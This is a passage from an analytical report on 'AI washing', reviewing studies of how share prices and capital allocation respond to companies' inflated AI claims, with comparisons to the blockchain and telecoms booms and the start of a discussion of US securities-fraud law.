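The conditions that accompanied the largest share-price jumps in earlier booms also exist in the AI boom. Small companies with low-priced shares still attract individual investors who want a stake in a popular technology, and outsiders still can't easily check claims about software. The earlier booms suggest that such companies' shares will rise sharply when they announce a link to AI, rise more if AI shares in general are rising, and lose most of the gain when investor sentiment changes.

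The same studies suggest that large companies would see much smaller share price gains. In the draft by Autore and colleagues, the most expensive third of shares did not rise at all on blockchain news. When a bank with 200,000 employees mentions AI on an earnings call, hundreds of other things affect its value, and professional analysts follow it closely. Most of the companies in Li's study of AI talk are more like the bank than Long Blockchain, so the 74% and 81% figures are a poor guide to how much their managers could gain by exaggerating.

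AI also differs from blockchain in that it has quickly delivered a good deal. When Cioroianu and colleagues looked for working blockchain projects two years later, they found none. If an AI company exaggerates what its product can do today, better models may make the claim true within a year. Share prices would then reverse less often, even after claims that were false when made.

AI claims would be harder to sort too. A drinks company can now license a language model and put a chatbot on its website within a week, but it could not easily have obtained a working blockchain business in 2017. Its 8-K would describe a real product, so under the rules that Cheng and colleagues used, the filing would probably count as "existing" even if the chatbot did little for sales.

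## Do share prices reward AI claims, and do the gains last?

Studies of American and Chinese companies find that share prices rise a little when managers talk about AI. The gains are much smaller than those in the dotcom and blockchain booms, mainly because most of the companies talking about AI are much larger. It is less clear whether prices rise as much when the talk is empty as when it has some substance, or whether the gains later disappear.

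### The three days around an earnings call

Li measured how far each company's shares moved, relative to the market, from the day before an earnings announcement to the day after. When a company talked about AI one standard deviation more than it usually did, its abnormal return was 0.25 percentage points higher. Li's text gives the unit as a "basis point", but that must be a slip. In the same regression, a one-standard-deviation earnings surprise is worth 1.04 on the same scale. If the unit were basis points, that would be about a hundredth of a percent, which is too small a response to surprising profits. Li's 2026 poster also puts the gain from AI talk at 0.2%.

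One standard deviation of talk is about three or four AI phrases in a 5,000-word presentation, which cost nothing to write. A 0.25% gain is about a quarter of the effect of a typical earnings surprise. For a company worth $5 billion, it amounts to $12.5 million, and a chief executive who holds $500 million of the shares would be $1.25 million richer on paper.

The share of staff in AI jobs had no detectable effect on the three-day return. Li takes this to mean that investors reward rhetoric over substance in the short term. But investors may have had no news about staffing to react to, because a company's AI staff changes slowly and managers rarely announce the number on a call.

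For inflated claims, the more important question is whether talking about AI raises a company's share price when the company does no AI work. Li identifies companies that talked about AI on a call but had no AI staff in the following four quarters. Their estimated gain is 0.13 points, about half of the 0.25-point gain, and a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that it can't be distinguished statistically from either zero or 0.25. Li concludes that companies can move their share prices by talking about AI "even in the absence of real investment", but the evidence of a gain is clear only for companies that did have AI staff.

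The timing of the data is also uncertain. Li's table labels the talk as the previous quarter's, while the return is the current quarter's. If the label is right, the 0.25 isn't a reaction to the talk, because investors had heard it three months earlier. The label is probably a mistake, since the text describes a reaction to the current call, but the short-run result depends on that.

### The following year

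Li also measures buy-and-hold returns over 180, 270 and 360 days. The table below gives the abnormal return, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more AI talk or AI staff, after controls for size, valuation, research spending and similar traits. Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 5% level. The column for firms that talk about AI but have no AI staff adds two of Li's coefficients, and Li does not test the sum.

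| Window | Talkers with AI staff | Talkers without AI staff | Gap between them | More AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | +0.25* | +0.13 | −0.13 | −0.3 |
| 180 days | +0.87* | −0.01 | −0.88 | +5.4 |
| 270 days | +1.47* | −0.57 | −2.04* | +24.2* |
| 360 days | +1.39 | −1.16 | −2.56* | +25.2* |

The penalty for empty talk, shown in the gap column, is statistically significant only at 270 and 360 days, and only with the controls. Without them, the gap at 360 days shrinks from 2.56 points to 0.75, well within the margin of error. Some controls are sensible, but a result that more than triples when they are added depends heavily on which ones the researcher chose.

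The gap also doesn't show that empty talkers lost money for their shareholders, because it measures how much worse they did than companies that talked as much and had AI staff. They trailed companies that talked less by about 1.2 points after 360 days, which is probably indistinguishable from zero.

Li's abstract overstates the results in this table by describing AI staffing as the only thing correlated with superior long-run performance. AI talk by companies with AI staff was also associated with higher returns, significantly at 180 and 270 days. In the introduction, Li says the penalty appears within 180 days, where the gap is not significant, and attributes it to institutional investors, although share returns don't show who sold.

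In the staffing column, an extra 1.2% of the workforce in AI jobs (one standard deviation) goes with a return 24 percentage points higher after 270 days, compared with five points after 180. It's hard to see what would make the gain more than quadruple in three months. Because most companies' AI share barely changes, the estimate depends on the few where it changed a lot, and some of those may have had a very good year and hired heavily. In the newer version, which counts AI staff more strictly, the gain is 9.3% over twelve months.

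The newer version also shows a clearer reversal for talk about AI, with a gain of 0.2% over three days turning into a loss of 1.9% within a year. This may be because it measures talk about plans, which may disappoint more often than existing projects. But it finds only 246 cases, up to mid-2022, in which a company talked about AI and then hired no AI staff for two years, so its results for these companies come from a small sample.

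Li also found that when a listed company held an earnings call within a week of selling new shares, it talked about AI much more without hiring more AI staff. The share-price gain associated with that talk was about seven times the usual 0.2% per standard deviation of talk, which would be around 1.4%. Managers benefit most from a high price just before they sell shares, so of Li's results, this one best fits deliberate exaggeration. But companies also choose to sell shares when investors are already enthusiastic about them, which would increase the gain even if the AI claims were all true.

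### A steeper rise and fall in China

Wen and Guo ran a similar test on about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025, excluding banks and technology companies. Over the seven days around an earnings announcement, one standard deviation more AI talk was associated with an abnormal return of about 1.26%, five times Li's figure. After 180 days, talk alone no longer made a significant difference. But for companies that talked a lot and invested little, one standard deviation more talk was associated with a return 7.4 percentage points lower, a highly significant difference.

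That penalty is about three times the largest in Li's table and appears in half the time. The difference may be partly real, since small investors trade heavily in China and popular themes can move prices a long way, but part of it probably comes from the method. Wen and Guo's return tests compare companies within an industry rather than each company with itself over time, so the estimate includes any lasting weakness of the companies that exaggerate. They also measure returns against an index of 300 large companies, which is a poor benchmark for small ones.

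Their account of the timing also goes beyond their data. They write that prices rise for three to six months and fall over the six to twelve months after the announcement. Their table does show a rise and a fall, but it covers only one window of seven days and one of 180, so it doesn't establish that timing and has no data on the second half of the year.

Wen and Guo also found that from 2017 to 2021, before the AI boom, the companies they flagged had talked more than their industry peers about blockchain and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), with no sign of related business afterwards. Investors could have looked this up at the time, which makes it a more useful warning sign than most. It also suggests that they could have discounted these companies' claims the day they were made, but didn't.

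*Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper, ranks companies by the gap between their AI talk on earnings calls and their actual efforts. It too finds that investors overreact at first, with overvaluation in the first three quarters after the call. Li's penalty becomes significant at about the same time.

### Announcements outside earnings season

Researchers can separate the effect of AI claims from that of profit news by studying AI announcements that companies make separately from their results. Kurter and Bhatti (2025), in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, studied 138 announcements made from 2019 to 2023 by 53 companies in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was 0.114%, which is not statistically significant. Returns were significantly negative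 for early adopters and for companies with high credit ratings, and larger companies did worse than smaller ones.

The British result is broadly compatible with Li's. If a large company's shares typically make unexplained moves of 1.5% a day, an average over 138 announcements has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. The true effect could then be anything from a small loss to a gain of about 0.35%, a range that includes Li's estimate. The British result does rule out a large average gain, such as 5%, for FTSE 100 companies that announce AI projects.

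*A trillion dollars race, how ChatGPT affects stock prices*, by the asset manager Mirova, summarizes a study by Marcin Pietrzak. Between January and May 2023, companies in the Russell 3000 index of American shares filed 59 current reports (8-Ks) that named ChatGPT. In 23 cases, the company's shares had a statistically significant abnormal return on the day of the filing or the day after. Chance alone would produce about six such cases if each share had a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive on each day. But companies also use 8-Ks to publish their earnings, so many of the 23 may be reactions to profits.

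The biggest moves in that sample were downward. Shares of Chegg, an online homework-help company, fell 25% after its February 2023 report and 50% after its May report, which warned that ChatGPT was hurting its business. Investors clearly acted on what a company told them about AI when the news was bad. They had good reason to believe Chegg's managers, who had no motive to exaggerate the damage. But managers who have seen a share price halve after a frank warning will be reluctant to issue one.

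Jia and three co-authors studied a wider set of companies over the same period. According to Mirova's *Corporate Responses to Generative AI*, they analysed 6,163 earnings calls by 2,015 companies and found that the share mentioning generative AI rose from 0.34% in the third quarter of 2022 to 9.25% soon after ChatGPT came out. Changes in how companies discussed generative AI were associated with heavier trading and larger three-day abnormal returns, but the returns were measured by size alone, so a 4% fall counts the same as a 4% rise. The findings therefore show that investors respond to AI talk, but not that they reward it.

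Jia's team also found a hint of the reverse sequence, in which a company's share price moves first and its managers talk about generative AI afterwards. The link vanished once the team accounted for traits such as how innovative a company was and how exposed its workers were to automation. Even so, managers do watch their share price and adjust what they say.

### Can investors tell a plan from a buzzword?

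Basnet, Elias and colleagues come closest to testing this in *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*. They searched for 18 AI terms in the business descriptions of 2,615 American companies' annual reports from 2005 to 2018. Two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, marked each mention as actionable if it set out a detailed plan, speculative if it was vague, and irrelevant if it had little to do with the company's business. They then measured the change over the next year in Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value recorded in its accounts.

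When a company introduced an actionable mention of AI, its Q rose 4.7% more than it otherwise would have, or 5.5% more if the company had not mentioned AI the year before. Speculative mentions were associated with a 2.1% rise and irrelevant mentions with a 4.7% rise, but neither was statistically significant. Basnet and colleagues conclude that investors distinguish substance from opportunism.

Basnet and colleagues don't establish that investors tell actionable AI claims from speculative or irrelevant ones, because they tested each kind only against zero and didn't test the differences between them. The estimate for irrelevant mentions is 4.7%, the same as for actionable ones, and it fails the significance test only because there were 79 irrelevant cases against 202 actionable ones. Actionable and speculative mentions differ by 2.6 points, with a standard error of nearly four, so the difference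 could easily be chance.

The study also found no share-price reaction in the three days around the filing. If investors were pricing the new claim itself, some of the gain should have appeared when they first read it. A gain that builds up over a year looks more like a response to what the company did next. Companies with actionable mentions raised their research spending by about 3.4% of total assets. Accounting rules may also explain some of the higher Q. Equipment and cash stay on a company's books as assets, but research spending mostly doesn't, so a company that moves money into research ends up with a smaller book value and a higher Q for the same market value. If all the extra research money would otherwise have stayed on the books, this effect alone would raise Q by up to 3.5%.

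The gain lasted. In a separate comparison, companies that mentioned AI had a Q 0.33 to 0.47 higher three years later than companies that had not yet mentioned it, against an average of about 2. The difference grew each year for most types of mention. A gain from hype would probably fade over three years, so this one seems to reflect improving business.

The effect was also stronger in years when few people were searching for AI on Google, whereas gains from blockchain filings were larger when Bitcoin was rising. Basnet and colleagues suggest that investors grow choosier during a craze. But their sample ends four years before ChatGPT, and a company that described a machine-learning project in its 2012 annual report was not following a fashion, as a company describing one in 2023 might have been. The result is therefore good evidence about early adopters but rather poor evidence about AI washing.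 Among companies outside high-tech industries, the group Li studies, the rise for actionable mentions was 3.4% and not significant.

A company's share price can also benefit from AI claims it made before investors were interested in them. Mirova's *Quantifying a firm's AI engagement* summarises work by Ante and Saggu, who sorted NASDAQ-listed companies by how much they mentioned AI in annual reports between 2010 and 2022. Those that counted as AI stocks had an abnormal return of 17.25% in the three months after ChatGPT's launch. The reports were already public, so no new claim caused this. Investors went looking for AI companies, and those that had mentioned AI were easier to find. Many were also technology companies, so the figure would include any rise across the whole technology sector.

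### Allbirds becomes Smartbird

The shoe company Allbirds announced in April 2026 that it was turning to AI. Its shares rose more than 500% in one day and fell back within days. The new business still had no customers or data centres when the company renamed itself Smartbird in June.

The case clearly resembles Long Blockchain, but one share price is only an illustration, not evidence of how investors treat AI claims. Short sellers contributed to the 500% jump. When a share they have bet against suddenly rises, their losses mount and their lenders demand more collateral, so many of them have to buy at any price, which pushes the share up further. These buyers may think the AI plan is ridiculous. The jump therefore includes forced buying as well as the mix of believers and quick resellers that made Long Blockchain's jump hard to interpret.

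The case is also famous because the share price jumped. If a dozen struggling retailers had announced AI plans that spring and their shares had barely moved, few people would have heard of them, but any estimate of the average price reaction would still have to include them.

Price falls are just as hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that the data engineering company Innodata lost 30% of its market value in early 2024, when a short seller accused it of exaggerating AI's role in its business and investors sued. Like a fall after a regulator's accusation, this one combines any lost AI premium with expected legal costs and wider distrust. Innodata does work in AI, and the short seller's accusation isn't proof of an inflated claim, since short sellers profit when the price drops.

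### Are investors fooled?

If the small rise around earnings calls is real, the explanation that worries regulators is that investors believe empty claims and overpay. Li and Wen and Guo both lean toward this explanation, because shares later did worse at companies that talked about AI but did not act on it.

That pattern would appear even if investors made no mistake. Suppose a company worth $100 million announces an AI plan that has a one-in-five chance of adding $10 million to its value and will otherwise add nothing. Sensible investors value that chance at $2 million, so the company's value rises to $102 million. A year later, one in five such companies is worth $110 million and the other four are back at $100 million. Investors did not overpay on average, but a researcher who looks only at the companies that never built anything will find that all of them rose by 2% and then lost the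 gain.

The two studies come very close to sorting companies by how their plans turned out. Li's flag depends on AI staff in the four quarters after the call, and Wen and Guo's depends on investment over the same period, so nobody could have known either on the day of the call. Sorting this way guarantees that the failures look like bad buys, just as lottery tickets look overpriced if one examines only the losing ones. Trouble at a company can also cause both poor returns and Li's flag, for example if its shares fall and it lays off its only two machine-learning engineers.

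The other possible explanation is that managers talk more about AI in quarters when business is going well, and the price responds to the good earnings news. Li's estimate hardly changes after controls for earnings surprises and profitability, from 0.251 to 0.254, which counts against this. But the controls can't cover everything managers reveal on a call, such as a higher sales forecast or a large new order. The near-zero return on separate announcements in Britain fits the earnings explanation, but it also fits a real effect too small for 138 announcements to detect.

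To separate the three explanations, a researcher could collect AI announcements made on days without earnings or other company news, and sort the companies by what investors could have seen that day, such as whether they already employed anyone to do the work. The researcher would then follow all the companies for a year or more, including those that went bankrupt. If investors are fooled, the shares of companies with no AI staff should rise and then fall back on average. If investors are paying a fair price for a chance of success, the shares should rise and then match the market on average, because a few large successes make up for the many failures. If earnings news explains the gains, the shares should hardly rise on the day of the announcement.

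Li could run part of this test on the existing data by using AI staff from the previous quarter instead of the next year. The reversal to −1.9% in the newer version may support the view that investors are fooled, if it is an average over all companies that talked about AI, not only those that failed to hire. The 2025 version suggests the opposite for companies that talked about AI and had AI staff, since their shares were still ahead after 270 days.

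Any such test will have difficulty with sample size. When most of the value comes from rare successes, a sample of a few hundred companies can easily miss them, making fairly priced shares look overpriced. The test also needs to cover a period when enthusiasm for AI falls. Li's calls end in mid-2024 and Wen and Guo's data in mid-2025, while interest in AI was still strong, so both studies have the same limitation as the dotcom one.

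## Do inflated claims send capital to the wrong places?

When an inflated AI claim moves a share price, some investors gain what others lose. Capital goes to the wrong place only if the claim also changes which companies get new money, or how those companies and their rivals invest. The evidence that AI claims do this is weak and mostly correlational. Research on accounting fraud, especially in telecoms around 2000, provides much stronger evidence that false corporate claims can misdirect investment.

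### Losing money and wasting it

Suppose a company is worth $100 million and has 10 million shares, each worth $10. It exaggerates its AI capabilities, the share price rises to $12, and it sells 2 million new shares for $24 million. When the truth comes out, the company has its original business plus $24 million in cash, for a total of $124 million, or $10.33 for each of its 12 million shares. The buyers paid $24 million for shares now worth about $20.7 million, so they have lost about $3.3 million. The original shareholders have gained the same amount, because each of their 10 million shares is worth 33 cents more than before. The false claim has moved wealth from the buyers to the original shareholders without reducing the total.

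Now suppose the company spends the $24 million on an AI project that turns out to be worth $15 million. The company is then worth $115 million, or $9.58 a share. The buyers have lost $4.8 million and the original shareholders $4.2 million, and nobody has gained that $9 million. If another company would have turned the same $24 million into a project worth $30 million, the misallocation is $15 million.

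Even then, the claim caused the loss only if it changed where the money went. The company might have raised $24 million honestly by selling 2.4 million shares at $10 and then wasted it on the same project. In that case the exaggeration changed who bore the loss but not its size.

Most share trading is between investors, so the company receives none of the money. A high price can still help it pay for acquisitions with its own shares or borrow more cheaply, but the most direct test is what happens when it sells new shares. Li's 2026 poster reports a jump in AI talk on calls held within a week of a share sale. The associated price gain is small, around 1.4%. If a company worth $5 billion raised $500 million at a price inflated by that much, the buyers would overpay by a little over $6 million. That loss matters to the buyers, but it would rarely change whether the sale went ahead or how the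 company used the proceeds.

Li also found that AI washing was concentrated in manufacturing, and that smaller and less capital-intensive companies were more likely to do it. Hype may lift these companies' share prices more than average, but they also have less capital to waste.

Start-ups are different because almost everything their investors pay is new money for the business. When a venture fund believes a false pitch, as prosecutors say investors in the shopping app Nate did, its money goes to a company it might otherwise have refused to fund. Misallocation is therefore most plausible in private fundraising, which is also the hardest kind to study.

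### Which investors pay for empty talk?

Li also examined whether professional investors distinguish AI talk from AI staffing. Li used a language model to identify 98 funds whose prospectuses, in their strategy sections, describe an aim to invest in companies developing or heavily using AI. Li then compared how many of these funds, and how many funds of all kinds, held each company's shares in the following quarter.

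The table gives the change associated with one standard deviation more AI staff or AI talk, after controls. Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 5% level. The last row adds two of Li's coefficients, but Li does not test the sum.

| Change at the company | AI-focused funds holding it | All funds holding it | Share of the company that all funds own (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More AI staff | +0.28* | +11.9* | +5.6 |
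| More talk, with AI staff | +0.05* | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| More talk, no AI staff in the next year | −0.01 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Li concludes that AI-focused funds penalize empty talk about AI and that general funds are slower to notice it. "Penalize" is too strong for the fund counts, because a company that talks about AI without any AI staff attracts about as many AI-focused funds as it would if its managers had said nothing about AI.

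The contrast between the two kinds of fund is also weaker than it sounds. For general funds, a company's lack of AI staff cancels almost nine-tenths of the gain from AI talk. Li's case that these funds are less discerning depends mainly on the lower statistical significance of that estimate. But their holdings vary for many reasons besides AI, which makes any estimate noisier.

The previous section's warning about hindsight applies here too, since Li identifies empty talkers by their staffing over the following year, but hindsight matters less for funds than for share returns. The share of staff in AI jobs changes so slowly that a company with none next year probably has none today, and a fund manager could check that on a site like LinkedIn.

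AI-focused funds own only about 0.17% of the average company in Li's sample. Even if they are good judges of AI claims and avoid bad purchases themselves, they can hardly move enough money to keep capital away from a company that exaggerates.

Wen and Guo found a sharper split in China between institutions that trade frequently and long-term institutions, such as social security funds. The frequent traders bought more shares in companies that talked a lot about AI, and even more when little investment followed. The long-term institutions' holdings rose with companies' investment rather than their talk, and were lower at companies that talked a lot but invested little. Wen and Guo attribute the long-term institutions' judgement to site visits, but their analysis of holdings includes no measure of these visits.

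The frequent traders may not have been fooled. They may have expected to resell at a higher price, as some of Long Blockchain's buyers may have. Individual investors seem more likely to have believed the claims, but this is an inference because neither study includes data on their purchases.

### Does talk go with less invention?

If money does flow towards companies that exaggerate, the harm depends on how well they use it. Li compared companies' AI talk and AI staffing with the AI patents they later filed. One standard deviation more AI staff was associated with roughly a quarter more patents, which were also more valuable and more often cited. One standard deviation more AI talk was associated with about 3% fewer patents.

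The staffing result is evidence that Li's staff measure captures real technical work, but the talk result is less secure. Li's patent data include only patents issued by the end of 2023, while the company data run to mid-2024. A patent usually takes about two years to issue, so the data miss many patents filed in 2022 and 2023 and all those filed in 2024, the years when AI talk was rising fastest. Li compares companies in the same industry and quarter, which removes the average shortfall, but companies that file more patents are also missing more. If those companies were also talking more about AI, this alone could produce a small negative link between AI talk and patents.

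Patents are also an odd measure of how well a retailer or hospital chain uses capital, since these companies can invest well by licensing AI that someone else invented.

Wen and Guo make the bolder claim that exaggeration by some companies reduces invention across their whole industry. The idea is familiar in economics. Suppose five start-ups with working products are each worth $20 million, and five with only slides are each worth $4 million. Investors who can't tell them apart will offer each one about $12 million. The start-ups with only slides get far more than they are worth, while those with working products may refuse to sell at that price and go without the money.

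To test this, Wen and Guo related each industry's average AI talk to the number of invention patents its companies later applied for. A one-unit increase in talk was associated with 12% fewer applications the next year and 15% fewer the year after. (They report 12.3% and 15.8%, which treats a logarithmic change as a percentage.) In industries with above-average AI buzz, the same increase was associated with 19% fewer applications two years later.

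These numbers give the drop in patents that goes with a one-standard-deviation difference in talk, measured across individual companies. Industry averages vary far less than individual companies do, so a typical difference between industries would go with a much smaller drop.

The bigger problem is that the link may not be causal. An industry that is running out of technical ideas will file fewer patents, and its managers may talk about AI because they have little else to announce. Wen and Guo control for the industry's research spending and concentration, but they don't apply the more careful methods they use elsewhere in the study, such as comparing companies before and after ChatGPT's release. They also don't measure whether money moved from honest companies to exaggerating ones, which they would need to do to show misallocation. The finding is a reason to investigate, but it is not yet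 evidence that AI washing crowds out invention.

### Do rivals cause exaggeration, or suffer from it?

Inflated claims could also mislead competitors. A manufacturer that believes its rival has automated its factories might rush into a bad AI project of its own. *Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) mainly studied the reverse effect, whether companies exaggerate their AI when competitors spend heavily on research.

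Ju ranked each company against others with similar products, first by how much its annual report described AI investment and then by its share of AI-skilled employees. A company that ranked ninth out of ten for description and fourth for staff would have a gap of five. The sample covers 3,862 American companies from 2011 to 2023. When pressure from competitors' research rose by one standard deviation, the gap widened by about 0.8 of a rank, or 15% of its standard deviation. The effect was stronger at companies with a low cost of equity and liquid shares, which can raise money most easily.

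To better test whether competitive pressure widens the gap, Ju used research tax credits that some states offer. A credit in Ohio encourages Ohio companies to spend more on research, which puts pressure on a competitor in Georgia without giving it any money. The gap widened under this pressure too.

That is better evidence of cause than a plain correlation, but Ju measures exaggeration using relative rankings, so the gap can widen without any exaggeration. If the companies in Ohio use their tax credits to hire AI engineers, the Georgia company falls in the staff ranking and its gap widens, even if its own staff and annual report stay the same. Ju's estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. They imply that the same pressure raises AI disclosure by 1.3 standard deviations and AI staffing by 0.5, and changes of that size should have moved the gap between the two by far more than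 15% of a standard deviation.

Ju also tested the reverse sequence, in which one company's exaggeration leads its rivals to spend more on research, and found no effect. This is the only direct test of whether AI washing misleads competitors, but it could easily miss an effect. It uses each rival's total research spending accumulated over five years, which one company's claims about AI could hardly shift within a year.

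Ju points out that companies that understate their AI also distort investment, because investors put too little money into them. Some of these companies have good reason to disclose little, since competitors can also learn from a detailed description of a working system.

### The internet that doubled every 100 days

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is the best-documented case of a false technology claim accompanying vast misdirected investment. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate that would increase traffic more than twelvefold in a year.

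Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, collected the available traffic data and concluded in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main American networks had roughly doubled each year since the early 1990s, except for a burst of much faster growth in 1995 and 1996. Over four years, doubling annually multiplies traffic by 16, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 25,000. Most network companies kept their traffic figures private, so Odlyzko's estimate relied partly on indirect evidence. A joint study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey also put growth close to 100% a year, though it drew in part on Odlyzko's work.

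Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had grown at that rate from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most people still had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second.

The exaggeration seems to have grown as people repeated it. The Commerce Department's source was UUNET, a large network company owned by the telecoms group WorldCom. In a 2010 message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network, not the traffic on it or on the whole internet. A company laying cable quickly can double its capacity in 100 days whether or not anyone uses it.

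Other companies then used the figure with investors. James Crowe headed Level 3 Communications, which was building a national fibre network. When he discussed its third-quarter 2000 results with analysts, he cited traffic doubling every three or four months as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand. Crowe may well have believed the figure, but the claim was inflated under this report's definition because no hard data supported it.

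The telecoms industry built far more than it needed. American companies more than doubled their annual investment between 1996 and 2000, and afterwards only 2.5–3% of the fibre capacity was in use. According to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), a blog post that cites The Economist, Odlyzko put the cost of unnecessary networks at $150 billion in America and $50 billion elsewhere. The estimate is third-hand and comes without its method, so it indicates only the rough scale.

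One statistic can't be blamed for the whole overbuild, either. Capital was cheap, a 1996 law had just opened local phone markets to competition, and investors were buying almost anything connected to the internet. Low use can also be partly deliberate, because customers pay for spare capacity to get quick responses. Odlyzko found that capacity on the link between Switzerland's university network and the United States grew by 165% a year while traffic grew by 88%.

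### How WorldCom's accounts hurt its competitors

WorldCom also falsified its profits, and later admitted overstating them by about $9 billion between 1999 and early 2002. It did this largely by recording fees it paid to other phone companies as investments, which made its costs look lower. In a 2003 law review article, Sidak argued that the false traffic reports and accounts together encouraged competitors to build too much capacity.

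Sadka (2006), in *The Economic Consequences of Accounting Fraud in Product Markets*, explains how a fraud like this can waste resources even if it fools no competitor. A company that claims to have the lowest costs in its industry has to behave as though it does, by cutting prices or selling more. Otherwise its board and investors will ask why it isn't using its advantage.

An invented example based on Sadka's model shows how faking low costs can lead a company to produce too much. The company sells its product at $20 a unit, and its total cost in dollars is twice the square of the number of units it makes. It earns the most by making 5 units, which cost $50 and sell for $100, a profit of $50. Now it pretends that its total cost is only the square of the number, half the true figure. A company with costs that low would make 10 units and earn $100, so this one makes 10 units and reports a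 $100 profit. Its true cost is $200, equal to its revenue, so it earns nothing. The last unit costs nearly $40 to make and sells for $20.

The extra output also pushes down the price for everyone else. In Sadka's model, competitors lose whether or not they believe the accounts, because they have to respond to the lower price. Consumers gain for a while, but the overall effect in the model is a loss.

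WorldCom's record in 2000 and 2001 fits this pattern. It gained market share from AT&T and Sprint in most of its markets while its true performance was much worse than theirs, and after the fraud came to light in 2002 its sales fell far more than theirs. But one case can't establish how common this is, and a company can also cut prices because it is desperate for cash.

Beatty, Liao and Yu (2013) ran a broader test in *The spillover effect of fraudulent financial reporting on peer firms' investments*. Their 2011 draft covers 35 accounting frauds by Fortune 500 companies, each in a different industry, and 2,305 competitors in those industries. They compared the competitors' investment in buildings and equipment before and during each fraud with that of companies in neighbouring industries.

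Beatty and colleagues found that competitors invested about 20% more in the first and second years after a fraud began. Investment had not risen in the year before the fraud or the year it started, and it returned to normal once the fraud ended. Larger frauds had larger effects. Among divisions of the same competitor, only those in the fraudulent company's industry invested more. The extra investment was also associated with weaker cash flows for at least three years, which suggests that much of it was wasteful.

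The main alternative explanation is that an industry boom caused both the fraud and the investment. The timing makes this less likely, as does the finding that the effect was no larger in fast-growing industries, where a boom should have mattered most. Executives at competing companies also bought more of their own companies' shares during the frauds, as one would expect if they had been misled themselves. The evidence comes from only 35 frauds that the SEC detected, many of them in the same few years, but it is much better evidence of cause than anything available on AI claims. Valerie Li's *Do False Financial Statements Distort Peer Firms' Decisions?* (2016) found that the effect also occurs after less famous frauds and extends to competitors' research spending.

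### Would AI claims do the same?

Competitors invested more only when the fraud involved revenue. Frauds that hid costs had no detectable effect on rivals' investment. Beatty and colleagues also found the effect only where the same financial analysts covered both the fraudulent company and its competitors. This suggests that rival managers respond more to apparent demand, which analysts help to publicise, than to another company's claimed efficiency.

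Most AI washing that researchers have studied is a poor match for this. It consists of vague statements by companies that use AI, many of them small, about technology that may never affect their sales. A competitor learns almost nothing about demand for furniture from a furniture retailer's claims about machine learning. A closer parallel would be a leading AI company that overstated its revenue or its number of paying customers, since other companies might build data centres in response.

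AI washing also seems to differ from accounting fraud in how the dishonest company itself behaves. Kedia and Philippon, in *The Economics of Fraudulent Accounting*, found that companies hired and invested excessively while their accounts were suspicious, which they explain as bad managers imitating good ones. Boyuan Li found no such imitation in AI. Companies that talked more about it didn't hire more AI staff. If nobody checks whether a company has AI engineers, it doesn't need to hire them to make its claims believable. Investors are still worse informed, but fewer engineers end up in the wrong jobs. Some companies may instead buy unnecessary software to support their story, which staffing data would miss.

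### Useful bubbles

A badly misinformed boom can still leave something valuable behind. A company that builds a network collects only part of the benefit, and much of the rest goes to its customers and the businesses they start. Investors with accurate forecasts would therefore build less than society needs, and some exaggeration could push them closer to the right amount. Odlyzko accepted that the traffic myth probably did some good, because it convinced people that the old ways of planning networks no longer worked. The Arpanet, the internet's predecessor, was built partly on predictions about reliability and efficiency that did not come true.

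The arithmetic supports some of this. If traffic doubles every year and nobody adds capacity, a network that is 3% full will fill up in about five years. But at a 10% cost of capital, a cable laid five years early costs 61% more than one laid on time, and the equipment to run it usually gets cheaper during those years.

The stronger reply is that exaggerated claims should be compared with accurate ones, not with no investment at all. Traffic was doubling every year, already growing faster than any other communications service, and companies could have raised a great deal of money by saying so. The exaggeration added only the extra cable, which people needed least. The benefit also depends on how long the infrastructure stays useful. Unused fibre still works decades later, whereas an AI chip that sits idle for five years will have far better successors. Data centre buildings and power connections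 fall somewhere in between. And a bubble leaves useful infrastructure only if the money goes into building it, so investors' money that a start-up spends on salaries and advertising leaves none.

### Does demand explain the spending?

The most serious objection to this concern is that small companies' inflated claims have little effect on where AI money goes. A few very large technology companies pay for most of the data centres. They can see how much computing their customers use each hour, and they would notice if that use stopped growing. A shoe company that rebrands itself as an AI business may lose its shareholders a lot of money, but cloud providers don't order chips because of it.

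Soto's Federal Reserve study gives this view some support. Capital spending rose after managers' talk became more technical, but the study found no gain in productivity, so it doesn't show that the spending was worthwhile.

Measured demand also depends partly on inflated claims. A start-up that raises $50 million on a false pitch may spend $20 million of it on computing, and the cloud provider will record that as genuine use. A bank may buy an AI service because a rival claimed savings it never made. Telecoms companies had the same problem when some of their customers were dotcom companies spending investors' money. A data centre also takes years to plan and build, so its owner is betting on future demand, not just today's.

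How much inflated claims misdirect capital depends on who ultimately pays for AI services. If most of the money comes from established companies that renew their contracts after a year or two of use, the demand is probably sound, since those customers can compare what they paid with what they got. If much of it comes from start-ups that depend on their next round of funding, inflated claims could be supporting far more investment than the small size of the companies making them would suggest.

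## Which AI claims do regulators and courts punish?

Most of the people US authorities have charged over AI claims allegedly invented something, such as a working product, test results or a list of customers. Authorities have seldom acted against companies that exaggerated AI they really had, and judges often dismiss investors' lawsuits about vague praise of a company's AI. Prosecutors have pursued start-up founders harder than they have listed companies, even though start-ups face looser disclosure rules. Court records and settlements are public, so the evidence on what authorities punish is good. Hardly anyone has studied whether the punishments make other companies more careful.

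### What a fraud case has to show

The general ban on securities fraud comes from Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. To win a case under these provisions, the SEC must show that someone made a false statement, or a true one that misled because it left something out. It must also show that the falsehood or omission was material, and that the speaker knew the truth or recklessly ignored it, a state of mind called scienter.

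The puffery defence follows from the materiality test. If a phrase like "best-in-class AI" contains nothing investors could rely on, it can't be material, even when the product is poor.

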